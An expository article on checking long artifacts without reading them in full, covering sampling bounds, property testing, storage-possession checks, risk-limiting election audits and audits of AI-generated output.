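# Checking an artifact without reading all of it: sampling, property testing and probabilistically checkable proofs

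## Why does checking usually require reading everything?

Sublinear checking means deciding whether a long object, such as a program, mathematical proof, dataset or contract, is correct while reading only a small part of it. "Sublinear" means that the amount read grows more slowly than the object's length, so the share read shrinks as the object grows. Random spot-checking is the oldest method. In the 1990s, theoretical computer scientists added two others. Property testing distinguishes objects that have some global property from objects that are far from having it. Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) are written in a format that lets a checker catch any false claim, with a known probability, from a few random reads.

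The problem now also arises in training language models. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a model being trained to write legal contracts. The trainers need a verdict on each contract, and the verdict depends on human judgment of every passage. Paying a person to read a long contract closely for one training label would cost far too much. But a reader who skips part of the contract may miss an error there, and this limitation can be proved as a theorem.

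### Terms and a running example

The artifact is the long object being checked, and n is its length in positions, such as lines of a program, records of a dataset or bits of a string. The producer makes the artifact and may supply a proof about it, and the checker decides whether to accept the artifact. The technical literature calls the producer the prover and the checker the verifier. In a query, the checker reads one position of its choice. *Introduction to Sublinear Algorithms* (Beame, 2014) also describes a weaker checker that sees only randomly chosen positions. Any limit on a checker that chooses its positions also applies to this weaker checker.

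A checker is judged by its completeness and its soundness error. Completeness is the guarantee that it accepts a correct artifact that comes with an honest proof. Soundness error is the largest chance that it accepts an artifact it should reject, whatever proof the producer attaches. Neither means much alone, since a checker that accepts everything has perfect completeness and a soundness error of 1. Textbooks often require a soundness error of only 1/2 or 1/3, because independent repetition shrinks it quickly. If a checker never rejects a correct artifact and accepts a bad one half the time, ten runs will all accept the bad one about once in a thousand tries. Each extra run requires more reads.

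The running example is a program of a million lines, so n = 1,000,000. Suppose that the program is correct exactly when every line is correct, and that a checker who reads a defective line always recognises it. These assumptions make checking easier than it is in practice, where bugs often involve several lines and careful readers miss them, so any limit that holds under them should hold for real programs too. We can then represent the program as a string of a million zeros and ones, where a one marks a defective line, and ask whether the string is all zeros. Raskhodnikova uses the same question as her first toy example in *Property Testing Tutorial* and notes that an exact answer requires reading the entire input.

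### The single-defect bound

Suppose a checker uses no randomness, reads at most q lines of an n-line program, and always accepts a clean program. Its choice of each line can depend only on what it has already read, so on a given clean program it always reads the same list of at most q lines. If a single defect is then placed on a line chosen uniformly at random, and that line is not on the list, the checker reads exactly what it read in the clean program and accepts. It can reject only if the defect is on the list, which happens with probability at most q/n.

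A checker that reads 1,000 of the million lines therefore catches the defect with probability at most 0.1%. Reading 10,000 lines raises that limit to 1%.

Randomness does not change the bound. A randomised checker is a probability distribution over deterministic ones, according to the University of Waterloo's *Query Complexity I* course notes, because it could toss all its coins before it starts and then follow a fixed procedure. Each of these procedures catches the random defect with probability at most q/n, so the randomised checker, which averages over them, does too. A defect on at least one particular line therefore escapes with probability at least 1 − q/n, which makes the soundness error for 1,000 reads at least 99.9%. Random choice still helps, because a producer who knows a fixed reading list can put the defect outside it and never get caught, whereas a random list is equally likely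 to include any line.

Adaptive reading, in which the checker chooses each position based on earlier answers, does not help because every answer is the same until the checker finds the defect. A run of identical answers fixes which positions it will read, a step Raskhodnikova makes explicit in a proof about a closely related problem.

### Letting the checker err one time in three

A checker that always accepts clean programs and has a soundness error of 1/3 must read at least two-thirds of the lines (q/n ≥ 2/3), which is 666,667 lines of a million-line program. Allowing it to reject clean programs occasionally might reduce that number.

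A checker that only has to be right two times in three must still read at least a third of the program. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, compares how often a checker accepts in two situations that differ at one random position. A checker that reads q of the n positions behaves identically in both unless it reads that one, so its two acceptance probabilities differ by at most q/n. To be right two times in three, it must accept the clean program with probability at least 2/3 and the defective one with probability at most 1/3. These probabilities differ by at least 1/3, so q ≥ n/3, which is a third of a million lines for a million-line program.

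For a single defect, the required number of reads is even higher, at least n/2. The checker must accept a clean program on at least two thirds of its runs. On those runs, a randomly placed defect falls outside the lines it reads with probability at least 1 − q/n, so it accepts the defective program with probability at least (2/3)(1 − q/n). This must be no more than 1/3, so q ≥ n/2. Mittal, in *Yao’s min-max for randomized query complexity*, derives the same bound using Yao's lemma, which implies that if some fixed mixture of inputs defeats every deterministic checker with a given number of reads, no randomised checker with that many reads can succeed on all inputs. Mittal's mixture is the clean program with probability slightly above 1/3 and otherwise a program with one randomly placed defect. If a deterministic checker has read fewer than half the lines and found them all clean, rejecting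 is wrong on the clean program and accepting is wrong on more than half of the defective ones, so its total error exceeds 1/3 either way.

Reading half the lines is also enough. A checker can read 500,000 random lines, reject the program if it finds the defect, and otherwise reject it with probability one third. It then errs exactly a third of the time on both clean and defective programs. The bound is therefore tight, and tolerating errors reduces the required reading only by a constant factor, so doubling the program's length still doubles the reading.

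The rule also applies beyond finding bugs. Goldreich proves his version for majority, which is like deciding whether more than half of a million ballots are in favour. A count of 500,001 is a majority but 500,000 is not, and telling these two cases apart with error at most 1/3 again takes at least n/3 reads. He gives parity (whether the number of ones is even) as a starker case, since changing any bit changes the answer.

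Some exact questions can be answered without reading everything, because many positions don't affect the answer on any given input. The Waterloo notes describe a binary tree of NAND gates, each of which outputs 1 unless both its inputs are 1. Once a checker finds that one input to a gate is 0, it can skip the other input and the whole branch beneath it. A checker that picks at random which branch to evaluate first gets the exact answer after reading on the order of n^0.753 positions on average. A checker can't skip lines this way in a program where any line could contain a fatal error.

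### Three assumptions

The proof of the linear rule assumes that every single defect matters, that the artifact keeps its ordinary format, and that the producer gives no help. Any method that needs only a sublinear number of reads drops at least one of these assumptions.

If single defects do not matter, the checker only has to reject artifacts that are ε-far from correct, meaning that more than a fraction ε of their positions would have to change. Random reads then hit a defect at a rate that depends on ε and not on n, so the bound no longer applies. In Beame's account, the tradeoff is that answers can no longer be exact. Goldreich lists situations in which this is reasonable, including objects that are almost as useful when nearly correct, and quick tests that screen out bad objects before a full check. A training set with a few mislabelled records plausibly qualifies, but a program with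 one exploitable line does not.

Format matters because in ordinary text a clean program and a defective one can differ in a single line. An error-correcting code writes data redundantly, so that the encodings of any two different messages differ in many positions. If the producer writes the program in such a code, changing one line of the original changes a large share of the encoded text. Goldreich points out that an approximate decision about the encoded version then amounts to an exact decision about the object itself. He calls this representation contrived and warns that recovering even one bit of the original may take more than a sublinear number of reads. PCPs similarly depend on rewriting the proof.

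Help from the producer does not by itself let the checker read less. The Waterloo notes define a certificate as a set of positions whose values settle the answer on their own. The bad line alone certifies that a program is defective, but certifying a clean program takes all million lines, so an honest producer cannot prove it clean by pointing at a few of them. A written proof or a conversation is not enough either, because a dishonest producer can attach the clean version's proof to the defective program and answer every question as if the program were clean. A checker that never reads the bad line cannot detect this, so the q/n bound still holds. This is why *Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) only requires a sublinear checker to reject inputs that are far from valid, even though the checker can talk to a prover. The producer's help reduces the reading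 when the checker also gives up exactness or the artifact changes format.

By contrast, a rival who wants the artifact to fail and knows which line is bad can identify it in about 20 bits, and the checker then reads that line. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, builds on this asymmetry.

### Four kinds of cost

So far this section has counted only the positions a checker reads. In the model behind this count, described in the Waterloo notes, the checker may do any amount of computation between queries. This strengthens the linear rule, because even unlimited computing power doesn't let a checker find a defect on a line it has not read. But when a result shows that a few queries are enough, the checker may still need a long time to run. Goldreich therefore calls a tester efficient only if its running time is almost linear in its number of queries. The number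 of queries can also be large even when it is constant. Harsha and Sudan mention an estimate of about a million for an early PCP construction whose query count does not depend on the length of the proof.

A checker that reads only a few bits of a proof can still take a long time to run. Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2006) stress this point about earlier PCPs in *Short PCPs Verifiable in Polylogarithmic Time*. Some of those checkers did long computations on an algebraic encoding of the input. A more basic obstacle is that the checker must know what claim the proof is supposed to establish. For example, suppose the claim is "the following million-line program never divides by zero". The checker may need only a few bits of the proof, but the program is part of the claim, so the checker has to read it. Ben-Sasson and colleagues therefore split the input into an explicit part and an implicit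 part. The checker reads all of the explicit part, which takes time at least linear in its length. It can only query the implicit part, and its running time there can be tiny compared with the length, but it learns only that this part is close to valid. The checker can therefore run in sublinear time and still give an exact guarantee when a short claim has a long proof, as with a claim about the output of a short program that runs for a trillion steps. Moving the million-line program into the implicit part would save time, but the checker might then accept a program with a few bad lines.

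Human judgments are a third resource that checking can use, and often the most expensive. Chen and colleagues model the human judge as an oracle, a source of answers that the checker can consult but whose inner workings the proof system cannot use. They count questions to the oracle separately from running time, and the two can differ widely. In one of their protocols, for oracles with a special algebraic structure, the checker asks a single question, but its running time still grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input. As with the linear rule, if the outcome depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the checker has to verify them all.

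*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can verify a claimed score of an AI model. It separates collecting test inputs from evaluating the model on them, which means running the model and scoring its outputs. Suppose the smallest error in the claim that the auditor must reject is one percentage point above the largest error it must tolerate. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor then collects about 10,000 inputs but evaluates the model on only about 100, while the model's owner evaluates it on about 10,000. This is a hundredfold saving for the auditor if evaluation takes most of the effort, but not if collecting inputs does.

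The owner's 10,000 evaluations are part of the producer's work, which a count of the checker's reads leaves out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count only the bits that a judge reads and put no limit on the length of the debate. In one of their protocols, for a computation of a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, but one of the debaters has to write out the value of every gate.

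## How much does a random sample reveal?

A checker has to read at least half of a program to find a single bad line reliably. It needs only a few hundred random reads if it just has to catch programs in which 1% of the lines are bad. Suppose a share ε of the lines are defective. A randomly drawn line is clean with probability 1 − ε, so s independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − ε)^s. The checker therefore finds at least one defect with probability

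1 − (1 − ε)^s.

The artifact's length does not appear in this formula. If 1% of the lines are defective, 299 draws find a defect 95% of the time and 459 draws find one 99% of the time, whether the program has a million lines or a billion. The formula assumes that the checker can draw the same line twice. Drawing distinct lines is slightly more likely to find a defect, but the difference matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the artifact.

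Since (1 − ε)^s is at most e^(−εs), the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. No other way of choosing lines reduces this number by more than a constant factor. Raskhodnikova proves this by dividing the artifact into 1/ε equal blocks and filling one random block with defects. A checker that makes fewer than 1/(3ε) reads leaves more than two thirds of the blocks unread, so it misses the defects more than two thirds of the time. For ε = 1%, a checker needs at least 34 reads to be right two times in three.

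### What a clean sample shows

In practice the checker does not know ε and has to infer it from the sample. If s random draws turn up no defect, the "rule of three" gives an upper bound of about 3/s on the defect rate, with 95% confidence. This is because a sample would be clean with probability about e^(−3), or 5%, if the rate were 3/s. So if 300 sampled lines are all clean, the checker can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but a million-line program could still contain almost 10,000 bad lines.

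*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact version of the rule to a detector of AI-written text. To show with 95% confidence that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-written document in 1,000, an auditor needs 2,995 such documents without a false alert. The auditor must fix that number in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good requires a different calculation. The documents must also be independent, and several by one author may not be. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many audits, not the probability that this detector's false-alert rate is below one in 1,000.

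Testing several claims at once requires more samples for each claim. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), 29 samples without a miss are enough to certify that one search system misses at most 10% of what it should find. Certifying ten systems together takes 51 such samples for each, because the ten chances of a false certificate add up.

Estimating a defect rate takes far more samples than detecting that defects exist. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the defect rate in s random samples differs from the true rate by g or more is at most 2e^(−2sg²). Setting this bound to 5% gives s = ln(40)/(2g²), or about 18,400 samples for a margin of one percentage point. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. These figures cover the worst case, and estimating a rate already known to be near 1% takes far fewer samples.

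*MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, mixes up estimating an error rate with detecting an error. It reports a manual check of 2,000 translated items, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, and concludes that the check would almost certainly have revealed any systematic translation error affecting more than about 2% of the benchmark. The check could detect much rarer errors than that. By the rule of three, 2,000 checks have a 95% chance of including an error that affects only 0.15% of the items, though the reviewer must still recognise it.

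The difference matters when people do the checking. Reviewers for *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, used an AI-written guide to work faster. They spent a median of 88 seconds per item and checked 30 to 40 items an hour. At that rate, 299 checks take seven and a half to ten hours, and 18,400 take at least 460 hours.

### What the draw requires

The formula applies only if a reviewer can judge each unit alone. Suppose two clauses of a contract contradict each other, but each looks fine by itself. A random sample of 1% of the clauses contains both with probability of about 0.01², or one in 10,000.

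The producer must also fix the artifact before the draw and be unable to predict which lines will be chosen. Otherwise it could repair those lines and leave the rest. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, advise election officials against choosing ballots "arbitrarily", drawing slips of paper or using proprietary software such as Excel, because observers cannot confirm that every ballot had an equal chance. They recommend rolling dice to produce a starting number, or seed, for a public pseudorandom number generator. If several people contribute digits, one honest participant is enough to prevent rigging. Anyone with the seed can recompute the list of ballots, which lets observers check the selection but also means the seed must be generated after the artifact is final.

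### Reviewers who miss defects

If a share ε of the items are defective and a reviewer recognises only a share r of the defects it reads, each draw exposes a defect with probability rε. The chance of detecting at least one defect in s draws is then 1 − (1 − rε)^s, and the sample needed for a given chance of detection grows by a factor of about 1/r.

One way to measure r is to plant known defects. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test with 65 defects planted in scientific code. The AI reviewer rejected 46 of them, 44 (68% of the 65) for the right reason. If a reviewer caught defective lines at that 68% rate, the earlier example would need 442 draws instead of 299.

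This correction assumes that misses are random, but reviewers miss some defects however often they look. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had models from three families read 110 defective programs that had already passed a set of visible tests. Across twenty readings, the models flagged 48% of the programs at least once and never flagged the other 57. The same readings also flagged 36% of the correct programs. The paper cautions that such figures depend partly on how clearly the benchmark specifies correct behaviour. Rereading does not help a reviewer find a defect they cannot recognise, and a producer who knows which kinds of defect the reviewer misses can make every defect one of those. A clean sample therefore limits only the rate of defects that the reviewer can recognise.

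False alarms also build up with sample size. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a person checks an AI's claim in many small steps and rejects it at the first failure. Each passed check is further evidence that the claim is true, but a true claim can also fail at any step. Under that rule, a reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of good lines would reject a flawless program 95% of the time after reading 299 lines.

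Flagged units need a second look because the checker may have made the mistake. In Wyoming's 2026 hand count of ballots, auditors in Campbell County found ten discrepancies between the hand count and the machine count, all of them mistakes by the people counting, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026).

### Harm concentrated in one unit

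A hostile producer has no reason to spread its defects through a program. If one malicious line is enough to do the damage, a random sample of 299 lines from a million-line program will include it with probability 0.03%.

Sampling in proportion to value helps when the checker knows what each unit is worth. In a ledger, a $10,000 invoice would be 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $100 one. If fraudulent invoices make up a share ε of the total value, each draw hits one with probability ε, however few there are. So 299 draws have a 95% chance of catching a fraud worth 1% of the ledger, even if it is all in a single invoice. Financial auditors call this method monetary-unit sampling.

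Weighting the sample by amount works for a ledger because the ledger lists the amounts. A program does not list how much damage each line could do, and a malicious line can sit in a logging routine that looks harmless. If any line could be ruinous, every line gets the same weight, which is uniform sampling. A producer can also make an item less likely to be checked by understating its value, since an invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value is a tenth as likely to be drawn.

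Another approach is to have reviewers check the items that an automated system flags as likely problems. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a language model's confidence scores to decide which AI responses a person should review. It aims to leave no more than a chosen share of the unsafe responses unreviewed. On a benchmark of 7,040 responses, about 30% of them unsafe, the share of unsafe responses left unreviewed was close to the target. But the method lets some unsafe responses through by design, so it is better suited to small harms that add up than to a single catastrophic one.

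### When audits deter

Even an audit that usually misses a defect can make it unprofitable to plant one. Suppose that undetected cheating earns the producer G, and that an audit takes place with probability p and always exposes the cheating. A producer who is caught earns nothing and pays a penalty F. Cheating then brings (1 − p)G − pF on average, which is a loss if

pF > (1 − p)G.

With an audit probability of 5%, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain to deter cheating. If audits sometimes miss the cheating, the calculation must use the overall chance of exposure. When 1,000 lines are read at random from a million and only one is malicious, that chance is 0.1%, so the penalty must exceed 999 times the gain. If the producer keeps its gain even when caught, the condition is slightly stricter: the chance of exposure times the penalty must exceed the gain (pF > G).

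The condition compares only the producer's gains and losses. The harm to everyone else may be far larger than G, and a fine cannot reverse a leaked secret or a death. Deterrence that works on average is then a weak safeguard, because one producer who misjudges the odds can cause the harm. Raising a fine beyond what the producer can pay also adds no deterrence, since a company with $1 million in assets would lose no more from a $1 billion fine than from a $1 million one. Penalties do not deter a producer that wants the harm for its own sake, and they prevent honest mistakes only where more care would have avoided them. An AI model pays no fines. Its developers can penalise bad output during training, but meeting the condition does not guarantee that the model will then behave as a profit-maximising producer would.

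### Checking stored files

A storage company can save money by deleting data that its customers rarely open. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) presents a spot-check that lets a customer test whether a server still has a file without having to download the file.

Before uploading the file, the customer splits it into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block, tied to the block's position. The server stores the file and the tags, and the customer keeps only the keys. For each check, the customer sends a fresh random key that determines which blocks to test, so the server cannot predict them. The server combines the tags of those blocks into one value and computes a second value from the blocks themselves. The customer uses the secret key to check that the two values match. The server also has to multiply each block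 by a separate random number, so it cannot pass the test by storing sums of blocks instead of the blocks.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the journal version by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives the example of a 4 GB file split into a million blocks. If the server has corrupted at least 1% of the blocks, testing 460 at random has a more than 99% chance of detecting the corruption. The customer sends 168 bytes and receives 148. The tags take up 128 MB on the server, about 3% of the file's size, and the customer stores about 3 KB. In an experiment with a faster variant that gives a weaker guarantee, sampling cut the time to check a 64 MB file from 1.8 seconds to 0.4.

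How well sampling works depends on why the server cheats. A server that wants to resell the space has to delete a lot of data, and sampling catches that. Ateniese and colleagues also consider a server that hides a small accidental loss to protect its reputation. If it has lost one block in a million, a test of 460 blocks misses the loss 99.95% of the time.

The remedy is an erasure code, which adds redundant blocks so that the customer can rebuild missing ones. In one version, every group of 128 blocks becomes 140, and the customer loses data only if more than 12 blocks in a group disappear. An attacker who knew the groups could do permanent damage by deleting 13 blocks from one of them. Encrypting and shuffling the redundant blocks hides the groups, so the attacker has to delete many blocks to do permanent damage, which makes detection likely. In a simulation with 1,137 blocks tested, the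 chance of doing permanent damage without getting caught stayed below one in 100,000, however many blocks the attacker deleted.

### Auditing elections

A risk-limiting audit uses a random sample of paper ballots to decide whether officials need to count them all by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit ends without a full count when the reported winner actually lost. With a 10% limit, a wrong outcome leads to a full count at least 90% of the time, and that count replaces the reported result.

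The simplest kind, a ballot-polling audit, needs only the reported result and the ballots. Lindeman and Stark give an example in which the winner reportedly received 60% of the vote. The auditors start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 1.18 for each sampled ballot for the winner and by 0.82 for each valid ballot for anyone else. A score above 9.9 confirms the result, and one below 0.011 triggers a full count. If the race was really a tie, the two multipliers average 1, so the score has only about a one-in-ten chance of ever passing 9.9. The auditors can therefore check the score after every ballot and stop as soon as it passes 9.9, which a fixed-size sample does not allow.

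If the winner's true share is 60%, this takes 120 ballots on average. It takes 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. The total number of ballots hardly matters. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where voters cast 13.7 million.

In a close race, a comparison audit needs fewer ballots than a ballot-polling audit, but it requires a record of how the machine read each ballot, which auditors compare with the paper. With a 10% risk limit and no discrepancies, they can stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's margin as a share of all ballots cast. Most of this number comes from the detection formula. Moving a vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two votes, so if the reported winner didn't really win, the machine must have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. Finding at least one of them with 90% probability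 takes about 2.3/(m/2), or 4.6/m, draws. The rule's 4.8/m is slightly higher, which leaves room for a few discrepancies. A comparison audit only has to detect errors, so its sample size grows roughly as 1/m, while a ballot-polling audit has to estimate vote shares, so its sample size grows roughly as 1/m². At a margin of 4%, a comparison audit takes 120 ballots and a ballot-polling audit takes 3,860.

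Merced County, California, ran a comparison audit after its November 2011 election to confirm two contests in the city of Merced. There were 7,120 ballots, and the closer contest, the race for mayor, had a margin of 2.7%. The county's voting system could not report how it read each ballot, so a researcher used separate software to read scanned images of the ballots, and the readings went online before the audit began. Four people each contributed two digits to the seed for the random sample. All 198 sampled ballots matched the software's readings, and the audit stopped.

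These audits have since spread to much larger elections. Texas ran its first statewide one in November 2026, for a US Senate race won by nearly 1.2 million of about 10 million votes, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). At that margin, Lindeman and Stark's comparison rule would require only about 40 matching ballots.

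Pennsylvania's audit that month compared whole batches of ballots (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Auditing by batch usually requires counting more ballots, because 100 randomly chosen ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts. Wyoming's law, by contrast, required officials to count 5% of ballots, whatever the margin.

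All of these audits depend on the paper ballots being intact. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" if someone has altered, added or lost ballots.

### Sampling AI output

In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code.

*Between the Commits* (2026) used sampling to measure how often AI coding assistants made false statements while building a codebase written entirely by AI. The researchers divided the assistants' responses into 6,818 components, such as factual claims and proposed fixes. Two language models scored a sample of about 3,900. Factual claims were by far the most common, so the researchers sampled the rarer types more heavily to get usable estimates for each type. They estimated that 23.0% of responses from Claude and 21.6% from Codex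 contained at least one inaccurate component.

A person then checked 400 of the models' verdicts, 200 that reported an error and 200 that reported none. They agreed with 98.2% of the verdicts on factual claims but only 93.3% of those on proposed fixes. The number of verdicts checked was about 6% of the number of components, though the models still read more than half of the components. The results come from one codebase, and they estimate an average error rate but don't show that any particular response is correct.

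An auditor who oversamples some groups has to weight the results. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce software vulnerabilities. Language models had labelled each task by whether its materials were consistent, and two rounds of labelling agreed on 1,400 tasks. Human reviewers checked 90 of these without seeing the labels and found two errors, a raw rate of 2.2%. Both were among 25 tasks drawn from a group of 149. Weighting by group size lowers the estimated error rate to 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels in the 1,400.

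The paper does not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some. Reviewers found no errors in 40 sampled tasks that the models had labelled as consistent. By the exact version of the rule of three, the error rate among such tasks could still be about 7%.

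## Which global properties can be tested with few reads, and which cannot?

Random sampling works when a reader can judge each position alone, but many requirements concern the artifact as a whole. For example, a list must be in order, records must not repeat, or a table of values must follow a single formula. No entry of an unsorted list is wrong by itself, so checking entries one at a time cannot show that the list is unsorted. Property testing deals with these requirements.

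### The definition

A property is a set of objects, such as all sorted lists of a billion numbers. An object is ε-far from the property if more than a fraction ε of its positions would have to change for it to have the property. A property tester is a randomised procedure that accepts any object with the property with probability at least 2/3, and rejects any object that is ε-far from it with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict makes both error probabilities as small as desired. Many testers have one-sided error, which means they never reject an object with the property.

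If an object lacks the property but is within ε of having it, the definition allows the tester to give either answer. Rubinfeld and Shapira defend this in *Sublinear Time Algorithms*, arguing that accepting such an object may do little harm and that rejecting it is no great injustice, because it does lack the property. Still, a producer whose artifact has a few harmless flaws cannot count on passing. A tolerant tester must also accept objects that are close enough to having the property, and this can take more reads. Fischer and Fortnow constructed two properties that can be tested with a constant number of reads, but that no tolerant tester can test with a constant number.

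### Testing whether a list is sorted

Swapping the two halves of the ordered list 1, …, n gives n/2+1, …, n, 1, …, n/2. Only one neighbouring pair, in the middle, is out of order. Yet sorting the list means changing half of its entries, because every number in the first half is larger than every number in the second, so numbers from both halves can't stay where they are. If n is a billion, a checker that compares 1,000 random pairs of neighbours finds the bad pair about one time in a million.

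Comparing distant entries fails on a different list. In 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, … half the entries are again wrong, but each number is out of order only with its immediate neighbour. Two random positions form a bad pair with probability about one in a billion. A checker that reads random positions and compares every pair needs about 47,000 reads to find a bad pair two times in three.

Using both tests together helps, but *Lecture 15* (Beame, 2014) shows that mixing the two patterns defeats the combination. Suppose the list consists of blocks of 2,000 entries, each a sorted run of 1,000 numbers followed by a sorted run of 1,000 smaller ones. Few neighbours are out of order, and random positions rarely fall in the same block, so the checker still needs about 1,500 reads. Comparing entries 1,000 places apart would quickly reveal the disorder, but the checker does not know that distance in advance.

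Binary search compares entries at many distances. To look up a value in a sorted list, it reads the middle entry, moves to the left half if the value is smaller or the right half if it is larger, and repeats until it reaches the value. Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, turned this into a test:

1. Choose a random position and read the number there.
2. Search for that number as if the list were sorted.
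3. Reject if the search does not end at the chosen position.
4. Repeat, and accept if every search succeeds.

A sorted list always passes. (The checker treats the earlier of two equal numbers as smaller.) To see why a list far from sorted usually fails, call an entry findable if the search for it ends at its position. Take two findable entries, one to the left of the other. Both searches start at the same middle entry and follow the same path until some entry separates them. There, the search for the left one goes left or stops, and the search for the right one goes right or stops. The left number is therefore no larger than the separating entry, the right number is no smaller, and at least one of these inequalities is strict, so the left number is smaller than the right one. Since this holds for any two findable entries, the findable entries form an increasing sequence.

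One could therefore sort the list by changing only the entries that are not findable. If the list is ε-far from sorted, these must make up more than a fraction ε of it, and each random search fails with probability greater than ε. The chance that 2/ε searches all succeed is then less than

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < e^(−2) < 1/7.

For a billion distinct entries and ε = 1%, the checker runs 200 searches of about 30 reads each, so it reads about 6,000 entries, or 0.0006% of the list. Doubling the list's length adds only one read to each search.

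The test lets the checker judge a global requirement one position at a time, so the detection formula for random samples applies again. After 459 searches, which take about 14,000 reads, the chance of catching a list that is 1% wrong rises to 99%.

### Checking a program's output against its input

Ergün and colleagues designed spot-checkers to check the results of programs with little extra computation, and compared them to highway patrols that stop cars at random points. A spot-checker must take much less time than reading the program's input and output would. It must pass a correct result and fail one that is far from correct, each with probability at least 3/4.

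A spot-checker for a sorting program must compare the output with the input, because a program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3, … also produces a sorted list. The checker picks random entries from the input and searches for them in the output by binary search. If the input and output have the same length and no repeated entries, and nearly every input entry appears in the output, then few output entries are missing from the input. For a fixed ε, a constant number of these searches is enough, so the whole check still takes a number of steps proportional to log n.

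What a pass means depends on how the test measures distance. Suppose the output is sorted but lacks the smallest entry and has a spurious large one at the end. Every entry has moved up one place, so a position-by-position comparison would count the whole output as wrong. Ergün and colleagues instead count the insertions and deletions needed to repair the output, and here it needs only two. This measure is more sensible for a sorted list, but it allows a program to pass after losing a few records, which in a list of payments might include the largest.

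A badly chosen distance makes a test worthless. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. It is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups. A graph that contains a triangle is not bipartite. Suppose a program reports that a large graph is not bipartite, and the checker only has to reject graphs that are far from non-bipartite. Adding at most three edges creates a triangle in any large graph, so no large graph is far from non-bipartite, and a tester can meet the definition by accepting every graph without reading any of it.

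The number of reads needed for the paper's other spot-checks varies widely. Checking that records are mostly distinct takes a number of reads that grows roughly as √n. In a dataset of a million records where each record appears exactly twice, a random sample of about 1,500 contains a repeated record two times in three. Checking a ranking built from pairwise comparisons takes fewer reads. A program may claim that the comparisons fit a single order, with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The number of reads needed to distinguish such comparisons from ones far from any single order does not depend on the number of items.

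### Testing whether a function is linear

Property testing began as a tool for checking programs and constructing PCPs, according to Goldreich, in *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing*. The first well-known test came from Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld. It treats the program as a function f, so that a query means running the program on one input. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to q − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at q. The function is linear if

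f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for all x and y, which here means that f multiplies its input by a constant. The test picks x and y at random and checks this one equation, which takes three queries.

Rubinfeld and Shapira give the best bound for this test. If the equation fails for a fraction δ of the pairs, and δ is less than 2/9, then f agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − δ/2 of the inputs. A function that is ε-far from linear therefore fails each trial with probability greater than 2ε, or at least 2/9 if that is smaller. For ε = 1%, such a function passes all 100 trials with probability below 1/7. The 100 trials take 300 queries, however many inputs the function has.

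The limit of 2/9 cannot be raised. If q is a large multiple of 3, let f(x) be 0, 1 or −1 depending on whether x leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. The equation f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) fails only when x and y both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2, which happens for 2/9 of the pairs. Yet every linear function disagrees with f on at least two thirds of the inputs.

A slightly weaker bound, that f is within 2δ of a linear function, has a short proof. For a fixed x, each y gives an estimate of the value at x, namely f(x + y) − f(y). Let g(x) be the most common estimate. Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the estimates differ from f(x), and the equation fails for each corresponding y. Since only a share δ of all equations fail, f and g can differ on at most a share 2δ of the inputs.

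It remains to show that g is linear. Two random estimates for the same x agree with probability at least 1 − 2δ, because they agree whenever two particular test equations hold. This is more than 5/9, which is possible only if the most common estimate occurs more than two thirds of the time. Now take any x and z and choose y at random. Each of these statements is false with probability less than 1/3:

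- g(x) = f(y) − f(y − x)
- g(z) = f(y + z) − f(y)
- g(x + z) = f(y + z) − f(y − x)

So all three equations hold for at least one y. For that y, adding the first two gives the right-hand side of the third, so g(x) + g(z) = g(x + z).

The definition of g also provides a way to correct errors in f. A user can find the correct value at x by choosing a random r and computing f(x + r) − f(r). The inputs x + r and r are each uniformly random, even though x is fixed. If f is wrong on 1% of inputs, each query returns a wrong value with probability 1%, so the answer is correct at least 98% of the time. Taking the majority of three tries reduces the error to about 0.1%. This self-correction works for every x, including those where f is wrong, so a user can avoid errors that the test did not detect.

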